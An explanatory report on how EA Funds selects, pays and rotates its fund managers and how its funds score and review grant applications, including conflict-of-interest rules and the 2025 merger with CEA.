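# How EA Funds chooses its fund managers and decides on grants

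## What is EA Funds, and who decides on its grants?

EA Funds is the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. People in that movement try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. EA Funds runs four funds, each with its own cause, so that donors who would rather not compare charities can leave the choice of grants to people who know the field. EA Funds reports that the funds moved more than $35 million in 2022.

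Donors pick a fund and pay into it, for example through Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. Each fund pools its donations. Fund managers evaluate possible grants and recommend the ones they want to make. A legal entity, rather than the managers, holds the money, and its staff check each recommended grant before they pay it.

Since July 2025, CEA has reviewed grant recommendations for due diligence and legal compliance. Caleb, Zach and Oscar set out the terms in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that April, on behalf of both organisations. CEA may not move a donation from one fund to another or spend it on its own running costs. Donors can therefore choose which cause to support, but nothing more specific.

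CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) argued that donors could let fund managers choose grants for them, so that a few people research donations in depth while everybody else gets on with other work. EA Funds added more practical reasons in 2026. It said that individual donors rarely hear about small new projects and tend to give to whatever is most visible, which often needs the money least, and that a fund can spread the cost of vetting and payment over many grants. EA Funds concedes that some well-connected donors may find better opportunities by themselves.

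### The four funds

The Animal Welfare Fund (AWF) supports work to improve the lives of animals in factory farms and to end factory farming. It also looks for neglected areas, such as the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and farm animal work in the global south.

The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) supports no particular cause directly. Its managers explained in 2021 that the other funds support direct work, while theirs supports work that could multiply the impact of direct work, such as events, fundraising for effective charities, and research useful to the whole community. The fund is small. In *Marginal funding at EAIF*, Harri Besceli counted 40 grants in 2024 worth $1.4 million in total, with about a quarter of the money going to effective altruism groups.

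The newest fund, the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), gives early-stage grants for technical AI safety, AI governance and the fields that support them. Grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. TAIF replaced the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. The LTFF covered catastrophic risks in general, though most of its grants in its last years concerned AI. TAIF supports work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI.

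Most of what follows does not apply to the Global Health and Development Fund (GHDF), because it has no committee. Elie Hassenfeld, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, manages it with GiveWell's staff, so its donors are in effect deferring to GiveWell. According to EA Funds' *Global Health and Development Fund*, Hassenfeld uses GiveWell's top charities as the baseline and recommends a riskier grant when he expects it to do more good. Isabel Arjmand, writing on GiveWell's behalf, expected a donation to the GHDF to have about the same impact as one to GiveWell's All Grants Fund.

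### Who does what

A fund manager evaluates applications and votes on grants for one fund. Most fund managers have been part-time contractors with a main job elsewhere. In May 2026, the EA Funds team page listed people from the think tank Rethink Priorities and the AI safety organisations METR and Apollo Research, among others.

The fund chair is the manager who leads the fund, assigns applications and oversees decisions. In the newer full-time posts, the title is "head". A guest manager is a fund manager appointed for one or more grant rounds or for a few months. An assistant manager is more junior and helps with evaluations. Advisors comment on some grants or on strategy but are not fund managers. The director of EA Funds is senior to all of them and is responsible for the strategy and staff of all the funds, and for finding people to lead them. Before 2026, the person in overall charge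 had other titles, such as project lead.

### From single managers to teams

In 2017, each fund had a single manager instead of a committee. Hassenfeld ran the global health fund, Lewis Bollard ran the animal welfare fund, and Nick Beckstead ran both the long-run future fund and the movement-building fund, which was renamed twice, becoming the EAIF. All three worked for GiveWell or for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

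CEA chose them for that reason. It respected those two organisations' research more than anyone else's, and their staff knew which grants Open Philanthropy was planning and so where gaps remained. At worst, a donation would add to Open Philanthropy's spending in the same area, which CEA still thought was a great outcome. CEA saw the narrower range of perspectives as a drawback. It also disclosed that Beckstead was one of its trustees and that the movement-building fund could make grants to CEA.

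EA Funds began as a three-month trial. Before the trial ended, EA Funds announced in *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* that the project would continue in some form. In April 2018 a community member named Evan asked whether either of Beckstead's two funds had made a grant since December, and learned that the last one had gone out in January. In late July he wrote in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018) that he was still waiting for the promised improvements.

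Beckstead made a final set of grants that month and stepped down from both funds. In August, CEA explained that it now wanted managers who could not make most of their grants through other means, because they would have reason to give the funds more attention. This nearly reversed the reasoning of 2017, when the main qualification was being close to a big funder. That closeness turned out to give managers a reason to neglect EA Funds, which was smaller.

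New teams followed in the autumn. Matt Fallshaw, an entrepreneur who also worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, chaired a team of five at the LTFF. Luke Ding, an early effective altruism donor, chaired another five at what was then the EA Meta Fund. Bollard stayed on as chair of the AWF and took on three colleagues. CEA expected several benefits:

- more total effort on finding and vetting each grant
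- more capacity to write up the reasons for grants
- a wider range of views and personal networks
- a chance for more people to gain grantmaking experience

It called the arrangement a pilot, and thought the largest risk was that teams would fail to agree or fall into bad group dynamics. Hassenfeld continued to run his fund alone as "something of a control group", and could form a team from mid-2019 if the other teams did well. Eight years later, GiveWell still runs that fund by itself.

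When a reader objected that the community had foreseen the old problems long before, CEA acknowledged that feedback from donors and the community had largely inspired the changes. Other readers criticized the new teams. Bollard had given two of the AWF's seats to Animal Charity Evaluators, a research group, and let it pick which staff to send. A commenter called Halstead, who had published a critique of the group's research, thought its record should have disqualified it. Bollard defended the two people but came to think that delegating the seats had been a mistake, since donors might mistake the fund's views for the group's. Another complaint was that nobody on the LTFF's team had a research record in the fields where it would be funding research. Fallshaw replied that the team would consult outside experts when it lacked the knowledge to judge a grant, which is reasonable but still leaves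 non-experts to decide when they need an expert.

### Out of CEA and back again

CEA hired Jonas Vollmer to lead EA Funds in July 2020. That December, Vollmer began reporting to CEA's board instead of its executive director, and EA Funds became independent of CEA's management. According to CEA's *Giving What We Can and EA Funds now operate independently*, separate leadership would let each organization focus and do more, since CEA mostly worked on community engagement and EA Funds on donations. EA Funds remained legally part of the same charity, which was also called CEA until it became Effective Ventures in 2022. A few months after the separation, EA Funds appointed new teams for the AWF, the EAIF and the LTFF.

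EA Funds was still not independent of Open Philanthropy after it separated from CEA. By 2023, Open Philanthropy funded the whole operations budget of EA Funds and a substantial part of the EAIF's and LTFF's budgets. The chairs of those two funds, Max Daniel and Asya Bergal, had both taken jobs at Open Philanthropy. Their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who by then led EA Funds.

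In August 2023 EA Funds announced a plan to separate itself from Open Philanthropy. The chairs of both funds would step down within months, and Parikh would report to a different board member. Instead of making a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 that other donors gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months. Parikh hoped that applicants would depend less on a single funder and feel freer to disagree with it. He also mentioned fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than its own evaluator thought necessary, which suggests that much of the influence was informal and that no one had asked for it.

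Parikh expected large funding gaps and difficulty replacing the chairs. The funding results were mixed. By late December the LTFF had used up its match, while the EAIF had drawn only $1.3 million. The separation was partial, since in 2025 Open Philanthropy was still helping to pay for EA Funds' operations, though no longer for its grants.

By then EA Funds had an eight-figure turnover and two full-time employees, and Effective Ventures was winding down. EA Funds could become an independent charity or rejoin CEA. Caleb and colleagues chose to rejoin CEA because they thought this gave EA Funds the best chance of surviving. Each fund's managers kept the power to recommend grants, and the leaders of CEA and EA Funds would decide together on changes to staff or process. If a fund's staff or process changed sharply, they would consider renaming it so that donors noticed. They thought this was most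 likely at the LTFF.

Grantmakers employed by CEA may favour CEA, especially when a project that competes with one of its programmes applies for money. The three admitted that they could not entirely eliminate this bias. This risk matters most at the EAIF, which funds work in CEA's own field and whose next head will also oversee CEA's grants to local and national effective altruism groups. EA Funds argued in April 2026 that part of the EAIF's value lies in funding work that CEA would not prioritise.

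The merger took effect on 1 July 2025 within Effective Ventures, because the plan to leave that charity at the same time was delayed. Zach and Oscar (2026) reported in February that CEA was still waiting to leave. By August, Every.org's *Transformative AI Fund* donation page listed Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc as the fund's legal host.

Loïc Watine became director of EA Funds in January 2026, after serving as chief research and policy officer at Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that works on global poverty. Only the Animal Welfare Fund had a full-time chair then. The EA Infrastructure Fund, the Global Health and Development Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund were in what Zach and Oscar called "maintenance mode" until the Centre for Effective Altruism could hire people to lead them.

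### Who runs each fund in late 2026

| Fund | Leader | Others who work on its grants |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare Fund | Karolina Sarek, full-time chair | Kieran Greig, Neil Dullaghan, Zoë Sigle, Urszula Zarosa and Ren Ryba (team page, May 2026) |
| Global Health and Development Fund | Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell | GiveWell staff |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | Post of head advertised twice in 2026 | Harri Besceli and Jamie Harris (as of November 2025) |
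| Transformative AI Fund | Lowe Lundin, full-time head | Caleb Parikh, as advisor |

The EAIF still seems to have no head. Watine began the search in April 2026, with a deadline of 22 April, and called the appointment one of the most important EA Funds would make that year. The post was open again in the summer, when CEA's *Head for the EA Infrastructure Fund* invited applications until 10 August. CEA does not appear to have announced an appointment since.

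TAIF launched on 11 August 2026, the day the LTFF's managers announced that they were stepping back. Their reasons included competing work and the legal difficulty of making unusual grants within CEA. Parikh explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the LTFF's reputation reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should have to earn its own. TAIF received a seed grant of about $0.9 million, roughly a quarter of the LTFF's remaining money. Lundin previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and ran Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors. At the launch, EA Funds was also recruiting a full-time associate program officer to evaluate grants with Lundin, and was close to hiring someone to run operations across all the funds. EA Funds does not seem to have named anyone for either job, so Lundin is the only full-time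 grantmaker TAIF has publicly identified.

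## How have fund managers and guest managers been chosen, rotated and paid?

Before 2021, EA Funds had no standard way of appointing fund managers and no fixed terms. Once the 2018 teams were in place, CEA and the fund chairs agreed on new members after consulting the existing managers and outside advisors. EA Funds announced one set of changes in June 2019, when four managers left and four joined. A reader complained that the funds seemed to get new staff more often than they made grants. Another reader thought this was unfair, since the LTFF and the Meta Fund had each lost only one of five members in the first year or so. Matt Fallshaw, the LTFF's first chair, was one of those who left. He cited a lack of time, and many later managers left for much the same reason.

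### The 2021 appointment round

In November 2020 the funds received a record number of applications, and managers did not have enough time to consider them. Several managers also expected to leave soon. EA Funds therefore ran a single appointment round for the AWF, the EAIF and the LTFF between December 2020 and February 2021. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere, 2021) describes the process.

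EA Funds asked existing managers, trustees and advisors to nominate people, and did not advertise the posts. It sent nominees the job description and application form, and they could nominate others in turn. Sixty-six new candidates applied, and some existing managers reapplied.

Candidates then took work tests or submitted existing writing, such as a work sample from an earlier application to Open Philanthropy. In the tests, they evaluated a grant and set out their ideas for active grantmaking, which means seeking out or helping to create projects instead of waiting for applications. Candidates for chair also wrote about the fund's strategy. In most cases, at least two reviewers graded each piece without knowing who had written it. EA Funds used interviews, references and internal discussion to settle remaining doubts.

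Vollmer made the final decisions with three CEA trustees: Claire Zabel, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Nick Beckstead. They appointed twelve managers for two years, with the March–April 2021 grant cycle as a trial period. Six went to the AWF and three each to the EAIF and the LTFF. Vollmer also chaired the EAIF until Max Daniel took over in July. Managers could reapply after two years, when EA Funds planned to run a similar round.

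The round drew 66 new applications but kept many existing managers. Four of the AWF's six managers had joined in 2019 or earlier. All three LTFF managers (Asya Bergal, Oliver Habryka and Adam Gleave) were already on the five-person team that the Long-Term Future Fund had listed in December 2020. Although the round was meant to add capacity, it left the LTFF with two fewer regular managers. The EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) got a new committee. EA Funds said it still had more applications than its regular managers could handle, and planned to appoint more people over the following months.

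### Fixed terms and hard choices

EA Funds appointed managers for limited terms so that it could regularly assess them and bring in new ones, while keeping some continuity and avoiding too many hiring rounds. Vollmer and Deere also hoped that a defined process would earn donors' trust, and that clear criteria for staying on would make managers more comfortable disagreeing with EA Funds or CEA. The fixed term itself may not encourage disagreement, because a manager who has to reapply has a reason not to annoy the people who decide.

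Another aim was to give good grantmakers money to distribute if they did not already control a large pool of it. The appointments only partly fit this aim, because Bollard already worked for Open Philanthropy and Bergal had just accepted a job there. EA Funds had considered Bergal's dual role and expected its benefits to outweigh its downsides.

The committee said it struggled to decide how much to rely on work tests, where strong candidates can have a bad day, and how much on informal references, which can produce an echo chamber. It took a middle course but was not sure that this was right. Another difficulty was that more experienced candidates usually had less time to offer. Some candidates also did excellently on one of the two main tests and below average on the other. The committee ended up giving slightly more weight to judgement about grants than to ideas for active grantmaking,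 and it planned to involve the best active grantmakers in other ways.

It also struggled to balance the EAIF between longtermists, who give priority to the long-run future, and neartermists, who focus on people and animals alive now or soon. Far more of the strong applicants were longtermists. A reader pointed out that everyone connected with the EAIF seemed to be a longtermist, although the fund is meant to serve the whole movement. Vollmer agreed that a wider range of views would help and had approached more neartermists, but still intended to appoint people mostly on their performance in the hiring process. Recruiting through nominations may have contributed to the imbalance, since people tend to nominate others who think as they do.

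The LTFF had a similar imbalance, because its managers' expertise was mostly in AI. Another reader wanted at least one of them to spend half their effort on other long-term priorities, such as pandemics or nuclear war. EA Funds received few applications on any one of those subjects, so it preferred generalists and relied on outside advice.

### Guest managers

The same announcement introduced guest managers. EA Funds expected three benefits:

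- guests would bring different viewpoints to grant decisions, and could give informal advice afterwards
- more people would learn to make grants, a skill that would also be useful in other jobs
- EA Funds could try out promising but less experienced people before offering them a regular post

Guest managers created extra work, mainly for people who were already short of time. The chair and EA Funds staff had to evaluate and train each guest, and other managers had to give guests' recommendations an extra check. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) described the guests as working "under close supervision". Donors and applicants also could not know in advance who would be on the team, because EA Funds planned to name guests only in its reports after each round. When a reader asked why the guests' identities were secret, Vollmer, who had not expected a two-month delay to bother anyone, replied that they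 were not secret and named them that day.

The first guest managers were Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Evan Hubinger at the LTFF, and Ben Kuhn at the EAIF. Luisa Rodriguez joined the LTFF for June and July 2021 (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). Linh Chi Nguyen and Michael Aird were the EAIF's next guests.

Hubinger is the clearest example of the scheme working as a trial. He was a guest manager in March and April, and by the middle of the year EA Funds listed him as a newly appointed regular manager. He had left by mid-2023.

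It was also suggested that EA Funds give promising newcomers small pools of money to grant by themselves. EA Funds preferred guest managers, partly because discussion and voting had stopped some grants that would have done harm. But appointing guests took work, and in 2021 EA Funds was already unsure how many more it would have.

The scheme lasted longer than this doubt suggested, although the role changed. The LTFF and the EAIF abandoned grant rounds in mid-2021, so a guest's service no longer had a natural end. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) listed five guests and four permanent managers at the LTFF, so guests made up more than half the team. One guest was Eth, two years after his first spell.

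Lawrence Chan, who worked at the AI safety organisation ARC Evals, appears to be the last guest manager EA Funds named. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes Chan as a part-time guest manager at the LTFF. The guest manager scheme seems to have lapsed without an announcement. The EA Funds careers page lists the AWF's search for guest managers among its finished or inactive hiring rounds, and the AWF sought ordinary fund managers when it recruited in December 2024.

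EA Funds also tried assistant managers. Around 2022 the EAIF had one, and Caleb Parikh was hiring more. He did not expect them to speed up late public reports much, because the managers who had decided on the grants still needed to explain their decisions. In 2023 he said that hiring people he was less excited about had made him less keen to appoint managers who barely met the standard, and more keen to create junior posts.

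### The dispute over private recruitment

Vollmer and Deere gave several reasons for keeping the process private. Fund managers control a lot of money and see sensitive data, and EA Funds thought it would be much harder to vet people whom neither it nor its advisors knew. It also believed that managers with large networks do substantially better. A public round would also have taken more of everyone's time.

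Vollmer and Deere reported that candidates recommended directly to EA Funds did substantially better on the anonymised tests than those suggested by other candidates or community members, but they gave no figures. The result is a good reason to ask well-placed people for names. However, every candidate in the comparison had come through somebody's network, so it doesn't show how many strong candidates a public advertisement would have found.

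Brian Tan, a reader, thought private recruitment was sensible for the regular positions but asked whether EA Funds could open the guest positions to everyone. Vollmer replied with a rough calculation in which 200 people each spent an hour on an application form and EA Funds appointed perhaps five of them, who would each work for about 50 hours, or 250 hours in total. He thought it was probably not worth spending 200 hours of applicants' time, plus staff time, to improve the use of 250 hours.

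Tan replied that a form for expressing interest should take only ten minutes. EA Funds could then invite the best 10 to 30 people to fill in an hour-long application. With Vollmer's 200 applicants, the short forms would take about 33 hours and the longer ones 10 to 30, for a total of 43 to 63 hours. Tan thought he had a 5–10% chance of being as good as the guests EA Funds would hire, and considered that worth an hour. He also expected to learn something about his aptitude for grantmaking.

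Vollmer accepted that this could be a good idea if EA Funds first found a faster and more reliable way to screen applications. He added that the private process would have reached someone as well connected as Tan. That may be true, but it does not help a good candidate whom nobody at EA Funds knows.

Vollmer's calculation also leaves out much of the reason for having guest managers. A guest who becomes a regular manager, as Hubinger did, contributes far more than 50 hours, and one who learns to make grants may use the skill elsewhere. Hours are also a poor measure of the benefit because better judgement matters more when there is more money to grant. Tan's proposal looks reasonable to me on these numbers, though it would have needed some staff time for screening.

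A former LTFF manager, replying in 2023 to Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), thought that EA Funds had recruited from too narrow a pool. The manager believed a fair number of other people could do the job well, especially with more time and support, but acknowledged never having hired for these posts. The manager had left because of work on the board of Effective Ventures after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed many effective altruism projects. One reason for not coming back was doubt about moving money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision.

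Bergal had found hiring hard, particularly in technical AI safety, because good candidates wanted to concentrate on their own work. She was not convinced that they should join the fund instead, and thought her doubts had made her worse at recruiting them. A commenter was puzzled, since FTX's grantmaking fund and the funding platform Manifund had easily found part-time "regrantors", people who each get a budget to give away. Bergal pointed out that regrantors choose which grants to look at and when. The LTFF asked its managers to spend at least five hours a week on whatever applications came in, though many worked less. Gleave had left the LTFF but was a regrantor at Manifund.

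She was also fairly confident that a lower standard would lead to worse grants. Weaker evaluators sometimes missed an important consideration, and she could not tell when they had, so she felt she had to read the whole application herself. This is a good argument against appointing weaker managers, but not against searching more widely for strong ones.

EA Funds began looking for managers more widely. The EA Animal Welfare Fund (AWF) advertised publicly for guest managers, with an application process that took up to seven hours, and paid applicants for their time on the work sample. In 2023 the LTFF invited readers to express interest in becoming managers, similar to what Tan had proposed two years earlier. Personal networks still had some influence, as the AWF advertisement said that candidates might need references, ideally from people the current managers were likely to know.

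### Planned rotation and actual turnover

The LTFF's membership changed quickly after 2020, but not in the way the two-year terms were meant to bring about.

| Date | Regular managers | Guest managers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave, Asya Bergal | none |
| March 2021 | Bergal, Habryka, Gleave | Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen, Evan Hubinger |
| Mid-2021 | Bergal, Habryka, Gleave, Hubinger | Luisa Rodriguez |
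| Mid-2023 | Bergal, Habryka, Linchuan Zhang, Caleb Parikh | Eth, Clara Collier, Matthew Gray, Lauro Langosco, Thomas Larsen |

Wage and Toner left around the time of the appointment round. Gleave, Hubinger and Becca Kagan had left by the time Bergal announced her departure in 2023. She said managers generally left because they wanted to prioritize their other work. Habryka stayed until the fund closed in 2026, more than five years after he was appointed for a two-year term.

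EA Funds does not appear to have repeated the reappointment round. The terms from 2021 would have ended in spring 2023. That summer, Bergal and colleagues reported that the LTFF was looking for more managers but did not mention reappointments.

The AWF also moved away from the 2021 plan, though it kept more of its managers. In late 2024 EA Funds said "regular recruitment" had given the AWF its team of experts. Two of the six managers appointed in 2021, Kieran Greig and Karolina Sarek, co-wrote a report with Zhang and others on the fund's grants up to March 2024, and both were on the team page in May 2026.

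So new people did join, but mostly because others had resigned or a fund needed help. Fixed terms were also supposed to make EA Funds decide every two years whether each manager should continue, and resignations do not require that decision. EA Funds may have reviewed managers privately, but it does not seem to have published anything about this.

Some of the turnover arose because the LTFF wanted people with other jobs, which could take priority over the fund. Parikh wrote in EA Funds' closing announcement that the fund had largely relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it supported, such as research or running organisations. He thought full-time grantmakers struggle to develop deep views of a field because they have too little contact with the work itself.

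Hiring fund managers is now a task for the director of EA Funds instead of a committee made up mostly of trustees.

### Pay

Fund managers worked as volunteers until March 2021, when they gained the option of being paid $40 an hour as contractors. The EA Animal Welfare Fund's (AWF's) advertisement for guest managers offered $60 an hour, also with the option of working for free. *AWF is looking for full-time or part-time fund managers* (EA Animal Welfare Fund, 2024) also lists $60 an hour.

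These payments were small for people with other jobs. The AWF expected guests to spend 6 to 20 hours a month on regular duties, so at $60 an hour they would earn $360 to $1,200 a month. LTFF managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week. A higher rate might have attracted a few more candidates, but most managers who left the LTFF did so because they lacked time, which higher pay would not have solved.

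Salaries for full-time posts have varied widely. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) expected to pay a full-time chair between $120,000 and $240,000, with the highest pay for candidates who lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, had many years of experience or had deep technical expertise. It planned to interview about 30 candidates, give them paid trial tasks, and start the successful one on a three-month trial. The search does not seem to have produced a permanent chair. By June 2024 the fund had stopped looking at new applications, Parikh was interim chair, and Zhang, previously a contractor, had joined EA Funds full-time, focusing on the LTFF.

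In December 2024, the AWF offered much less, at $60,000 to $100,000 plus benefits for a full-time fund manager. A contractor paid $60 an hour would earn about $125,000 for a year of 40-hour weeks, without those benefits.

The available pay figures for the posts that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) advertised in 2026 come from copies of the advertisements on job boards. DailyRemote's copy of the advertisement for a head of the LTFF lists a US package of $157,435, made up of a $143,123 salary and a 10% pension contribution, and a UK package of £94,711. An exceptional candidate could start as a director instead, on $186,665 in the US or £142,500 in the UK. Remotive's copy of *Head of the EA Infrastructure Fund* also lists $157,435, so CEA probably pays the heads of both funds at the same level.

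The advertisement for the LTFF post also described a longer selection process than the one in 2021: two test tasks, a short interview, three or four final interviews, a work trial of one or two days and reference checks. According to the advertisement, candidates could expect the fund to have a new strategy and probably a new name, so this may be the search that led to Lowe Lundin's appointment at TAIF. CEA does not appear to have published Lundin's salary.

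## How is an application judged, and what happens when a manager knows the applicant?

In 2021 EA Funds copied many of the LTFF's working methods to its other committee-run funds, so applications have since gone through much the same stages at each. Caleb Parikh, who then led EA Funds, listed the stages around the end of 2023:

1. The applicant submits a form.
2. The fund assigns the application to a fund manager, the primary investigator.
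3. The primary investigator evaluates it, often after questioning the applicant and checking references.
4. Other fund managers vote.
5. The fund chair reviews the evaluation.
6. External advisors review the application.
7. The chair gives the applicant a decision, subject to a legal review.

In practice, few managers vote on most applications, and advisors have often seen only a small share of them.

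### The form and the investigation

EA Funds tries to keep the form short. According to its *Get funding for your high-impact project*, as it stood in January 2026, applying took less than an hour and grants ranged from $1,000 to $500,000. In an email that probably dates from late 2021, Michael Aird, a manager at the EAIF, wrote that he did not want people to spend more than two hours writing an application, but thought that planning the project could reasonably take much longer.

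By 2021 the form asked for a CV, the names of the people involved, an explanation of how the project would do good, and references. Applicants did not have to check with their references first.

In 2021 the LTFF rejected about 40% of applications at a first look, while the AWF rejected less than 5%. Around the end of 2023, Parikh reported that under 10% of recent LTFF applications were obvious rejections, so a much larger share needed a proper evaluation than in 2021.

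The primary investigator reads the application in detail and may interview the applicant, read earlier work or consult experts. They then write a short assessment and give a score. The AWF also assigned a second manager, and the primary investigator asked for that manager's opinion before voting.

Aird estimated that the EAIF spent about one hour for every $10,000 it granted. He had not checked the figure but was fairly sure of the order of magnitude. At that rate, a $30,000 grant would get three hours and a $250,000 grant would get 25 hours. Managers spent longer on grants that were large, unfamiliar or potentially harmful. Aird was uneasy about the estimate when he joined but came to think it made sense.

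Managers did much of their checking by asking other people. Aird guessed that they consulted an average of about three outsiders on each grant they approved, sometimes none and often more than five. They chose people who could help with the specific doubts about each grant, and asked them to keep the application confidential. One of the fund's official advisors checked every recommended grant, but the others commented on only about 10% of evaluations, usually briefly.

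### Score voting

The Long-Term Future Fund's early teams relied more on discussion. For the fund's *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019), managers voted independently and also held discussions to try to reach consensus. Each could enter a vote and a suggested amount in a shared spreadsheet, and any manager could veto a grant.

By 2021 the funds used score voting. Managers score an application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves it if the average is above a threshold. At the Animal Welfare Fund, +5 was the strongest possible endorsement and −5 meant the grant would do significant harm. Its managers mostly discussed applications near the threshold of 2.5. Public descriptions of score voting do not mention a veto, so a manager who strongly opposes a grant may only be able to lower its average.

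The threshold depends on how much money the fund has. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, Linchuan Zhang and Parikh put it at 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023, when donations were low. They estimated that the LTFF would need roughly $5 million every six months to use a threshold of 2.5, and $7.5 million to return to 2.0. An application that would have passed in June could therefore fail in August. Whatever its budget, the fund would refuse a project that managers expected to do net harm.

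Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a leading university who wants a stipend for independent research. The applicant's mentor might be excited about the project while the fund's managers are not. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would fall a bit below 2.5 but just above 2.0. A better track record or signs of unusual talent would help the application, and evidence of deceit or reckless behaviour would hurt it.

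The scores are only rough measures of value. LTFF managers mainly tried to judge whether an application would reach the threshold, and took less care over those clearly above or below it. A grant with a score of 4 would not necessarily do twice as much good as one with a score of 2.

Aird explained that managers at the EAIF had five days to vote, or less if the applicant was in a hurry. The primary investigator's vote counted twice by default, and everyone else's counted once. Usually only about two people voted.

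He did not give the EAIF's scale or threshold, so this example uses the −5 to +5 scale and a threshold of 2.5. Suppose the primary investigator gives a grant 4 and one colleague gives it 0. Counting the primary investigator's score twice, the average is (2 × 4 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 2.67, and the grant passes. With equal weights, the average would be 2.0 and the grant would fail. If a second colleague also gives it 0, the weighted average drops to 8 ÷ 4 = 2.0, and the grant fails even with the double vote.

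So the primary investigator has the most power when few others vote. With only two voters, a primary investigator who gives a 5 can outvote a colleague who gives a −2 and thinks the grant would do harm. Aird said that the final decision usually matched the primary investigator's recommendation. The extra weight of the primary investigator's vote may explain some of this, but colleagues who have read only that person's notes may also have little reason to disagree.

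By 2023, the LTFF relied even less on collective judgement. Asya Bergal, its departing chair, said that only one manager looked at most applications before she checked the evaluation, which she did more carefully when the manager was new. If only one manager scores an application, there are no scores to average, and the chair's check is the only protection against that manager's mistakes. Bergal thought that the fund had gone from a lively forum to a "solitary grantmaking machine", and suspected that managers enjoyed the work less as a result.

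### Checks after the vote

In 2021 Nicole Ross, who worked on community health at CEA, checked the EAIF's recommended grants for possible problems before they went out. Aird thought this rarely changed a decision, though it sometimes led to further discussion with the applicant. Parikh later listed review by advisors as a normal stage for every application. Either advisors had become more involved by then, or his list simplified the process.

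Some unsuccessful applicants get feedback, which at the EAIF could range from a short email to a phone call. The AWF gave feedback only to people who asked.

The legal check comes last. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund is a separate fund that some LTFF managers help run, and it votes in a similar way. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, reviewers who know charity law check each approved grant, and almost all pass.

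Caleb and colleagues expected CEA's review, which began in July 2025, to resemble the one Effective Ventures had done, so the merger did not add a new stage. After a pause in grantmaking that summer, the LTFF and the EAIF gave priority to charities registered in the US or the UK, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*. Individuals and other organisations could still apply but had to allow extra time. The AWF could still accept every kind of applicant.

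Legal review also affected grants that never reached it. Parikh wrote in EA Funds' closing announcement that some of the LTFF's most exciting grants, such as those to individuals, for-profit companies or projects close to policy advocacy, took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for CEA. Over time he found himself changing which grants he would consider so that they suited CEA's operations. A high pass rate at the legal stage is therefore weak evidence of how many unusual grants the review discourages. TAIF still intends to make such grants, and EA Funds and CEA are working on ways to make the process easier.

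TAIF has published more about its aims than about how it makes decisions. When TAIF launched, EA Funds promised open applications, grants that are public by default, and quarterly reports with statistics and explanations of representative grants. Private grants will appear only in the totals. The first report is due before the end of 2026. TAIF has one full-time grantmaker, so it cannot simply keep the old committee's voting system. It does not appear to have said how many people must approve a grant, whether they use scores, or what happens when its head knows an applicant.

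### Conflicts of interest before 2022

Fund managers often know the people who apply. Aird guessed that at least 10% of the EAIF's successful applicants applied after someone, sometimes a fund manager, specifically encouraged them to. EA Funds has also preferred managers with large networks, who are likely to have more conflicts of interest.

In 2019 the LTFF had no detailed policy on conflicts of interest. A manager with a possible conflict described it in the voting spreadsheet, and the other managers decided whether that manager should withdraw. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, said the others had always agreed with the manager's own view. Managers did not usually withdraw because they had worked with an applicant, but the fund mentioned the connection in the public write-up. If a manager lived with an applicant, the fund usually looked for outside opinions. Habryka expected a manager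 to withdraw from voting on a romantic partner's application, though this had not come up.

CEA was meanwhile drafting a rule about grants to a manager's "own organization". The term covered any organisation that employed the manager, had done so in the past 12 months or was likely to do so soon. It also covered any organisation where the manager volunteered, sat on the board or had a substantial financial interest, and any that employed the manager's partner or close relative. Under the draft, managers could not propose grants to their own organisations or take part in deciding on them, except to argue against a grant. They could still give neutral information when colleagues asked.

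The rule mattered most at the EAIF, which could fund CEA itself. According to an older EA Funds help page, *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants*, the fund had given CEA money for both general operations and specific programmes. CEA had to apply like any other applicant, and managers closely associated with it could not advocate for the grant.

In February 2020, Habryka (2020) published *Request for Feedback*, a separate draft policy for the LTFF on managers' personal relationships with applicants. It relied more on disclosure than on recusal. A manager would have to withdraw if the applicant was a close relative, a current partner or a partner from the past year. Managers could vote on applications from housemates and close friends, but would have to disclose the relationship. The draft defined close friends as people who spend about four hours a month together, one-to-one or in a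 small group. Managers would not have to disclose ordinary friendships.

Will Bradshaw, a reader, thought this was far too lax and wanted managers to recuse themselves when the applicant was a close friend or active collaborator. Habryka preferred to disclose such friendships for a while and let donors say whether the friendships had led to bad grants.

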